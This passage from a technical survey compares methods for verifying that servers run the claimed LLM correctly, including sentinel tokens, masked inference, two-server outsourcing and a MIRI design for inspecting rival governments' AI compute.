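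Each path exposes some of the weights, so the check is not zero-knowledge either. FlashProve-Next also uses random samples but checks them inside a zero-knowledge proof, which takes far more computation.

### Verification from private inference

Some systems let customers use a model without showing the server their prompts. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use this secrecy to catch cheating. The customer hides three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the encrypted prompt. The customer knows what scores the correct model gives after these tokens because a trusted party has published them for many such sequences. The customer sets attention to ignore the sentinels, so they can't affect the real prompt.

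The server can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so it has to process all of them correctly or risk failing the check. A 100-token prompt has about 177,000 possible sets of positions for the three sentinels, so a server that guesses the positions is very unlikely to be right. A server that processes a random half of the tokens and makes up the other results passes about one time in eight.

The check distinguishes models clearly. When the same model ran with different batch sizes, its scores differed by at most 10.9 in total. One step of further training changed the scores by at least 471, and compressing the weights to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499. However, correct scores don't show that the server drew the next token from them fairly. Pal and colleagues suggest a small zero-knowledge proof for that step.

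They report that a variant of this method is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge prover they considered, for one pass through Llama-2-7B. FlashProve has since made zero-knowledge proofs much faster, so this advantage may no longer hold. Most of the method's extra computation comes from encrypting the prompt, and the sentinels add very little.

Maverick hides prompts with less work for the server. With the toy weights (3, 5), a customer who wants the result for (2, 4) can add the random mask (1, 6) and send (3, 10). The server returns 59, and the customer subtracts the mask's result, 33, to get 26. Computing 33 directly would take as much work as computing 26, so Merbaum and colleagues build their masks from data that anyone can prepare in advance from public weights.

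Customers who don't need privacy can skip the masks. A laptop could then check Llama 4 as it generated 7 to 15 tokens per second, with almost no extra work for the server. The perplexity of the models tested changed by at most 0.2%, compared with increases of 1.9 to 8.3% for Solberg's integer models. Maverick can stay this close to the original because the customer's device does the non-linear steps in floating-point arithmetic.

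*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) instead divides the work between two servers. Each server may cheat, but privacy requires that they don't share what they see. A customer needs 179 MB of local storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB for the full model. Like the other two systems, this one is for open models.

### The methods side by side

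| Method | What the verifier trusts | Who needs the weights | Extra computation | What it detects | Are weights protected in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | cryptography and the verifier program | prover | 72–94 times inference | wrong results from the integer model | no |
| Trusted execution environment | chip maker and physical security | isolated program | small | unapproved code | yes, but physical attacks can defeat it |
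| Re-execution | checker | provider and checker | up to one more run | any difference, if results are repeatable | no |
| Two servers and a referee | at least one server | both servers | one more run | any difference, if results are repeatable | no |
| TOPLOC | checker and statistical tests | provider and checker | one fast pass | other models, hidden prompts, some lower precision | no |
| Random paths through a trace | statistical tests | provider, though the verifier sees parts | milliseconds | substituted models | no |
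| Sentinel tokens | secrecy of the prompt and the published scores | anyone, since they are public | mostly from encrypting the prompt | substituted, compressed or retrained models | not relevant |
| Maverick | customer's own device | anyone, since they are public | almost none for the server | wrong matrix products | not relevant |

A company that wants to convince outsiders who don't trust it, without sharing its weights, has two main options in this table: a zero-knowledge proof or a TEE. The proof takes far more computation, while the TEE requires outsiders to trust the hardware and the people with access to it.

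### A design for rival governments

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how two rival governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The paper assumes that each government wants to cheat and to steal the other's secrets. Neither would trust a TEE, because neither could rule out that the other had tampered with it. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacturing without changing its visible layout.

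The MIRI design therefore relies on recorded traffic and repeated computation:

1. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter gives the operator an identical copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaves.
2. The operator stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it.
3. The inspectors later choose hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into an isolated system inside its own data centre.
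4. At least three groups of computers repeat the computation and screen the results for violations. The operator trusts one group, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. If all the groups agree, a short verdict leaves the isolated system.

The fast processors that repeat the computation don't receive the operator's claimed result, so a compromised processor can't simply copy it. The goal is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

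Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup plan and, once practical enough, could replace the isolated computers in steps 3 to 5. The inspectors' equipment would then never handle the operator's weights, which matters because even a few bits leaked from the isolated system could be consequential. The governments would still need the cable devices and physical inspections to look for undeclared work, including training runs.

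Existing provers would need further development for this role. A proof would have to connect the model's computation to the hashed network traffic. It would also have to cover the servers' floating-point arithmetic, unless both governments agreed to run integer models. The isolated computers can run new software, including AI systems that screen for forbidden uses, on old records. If proofs replaced those computers, the operator would have to prove the screening systems' computations as well.
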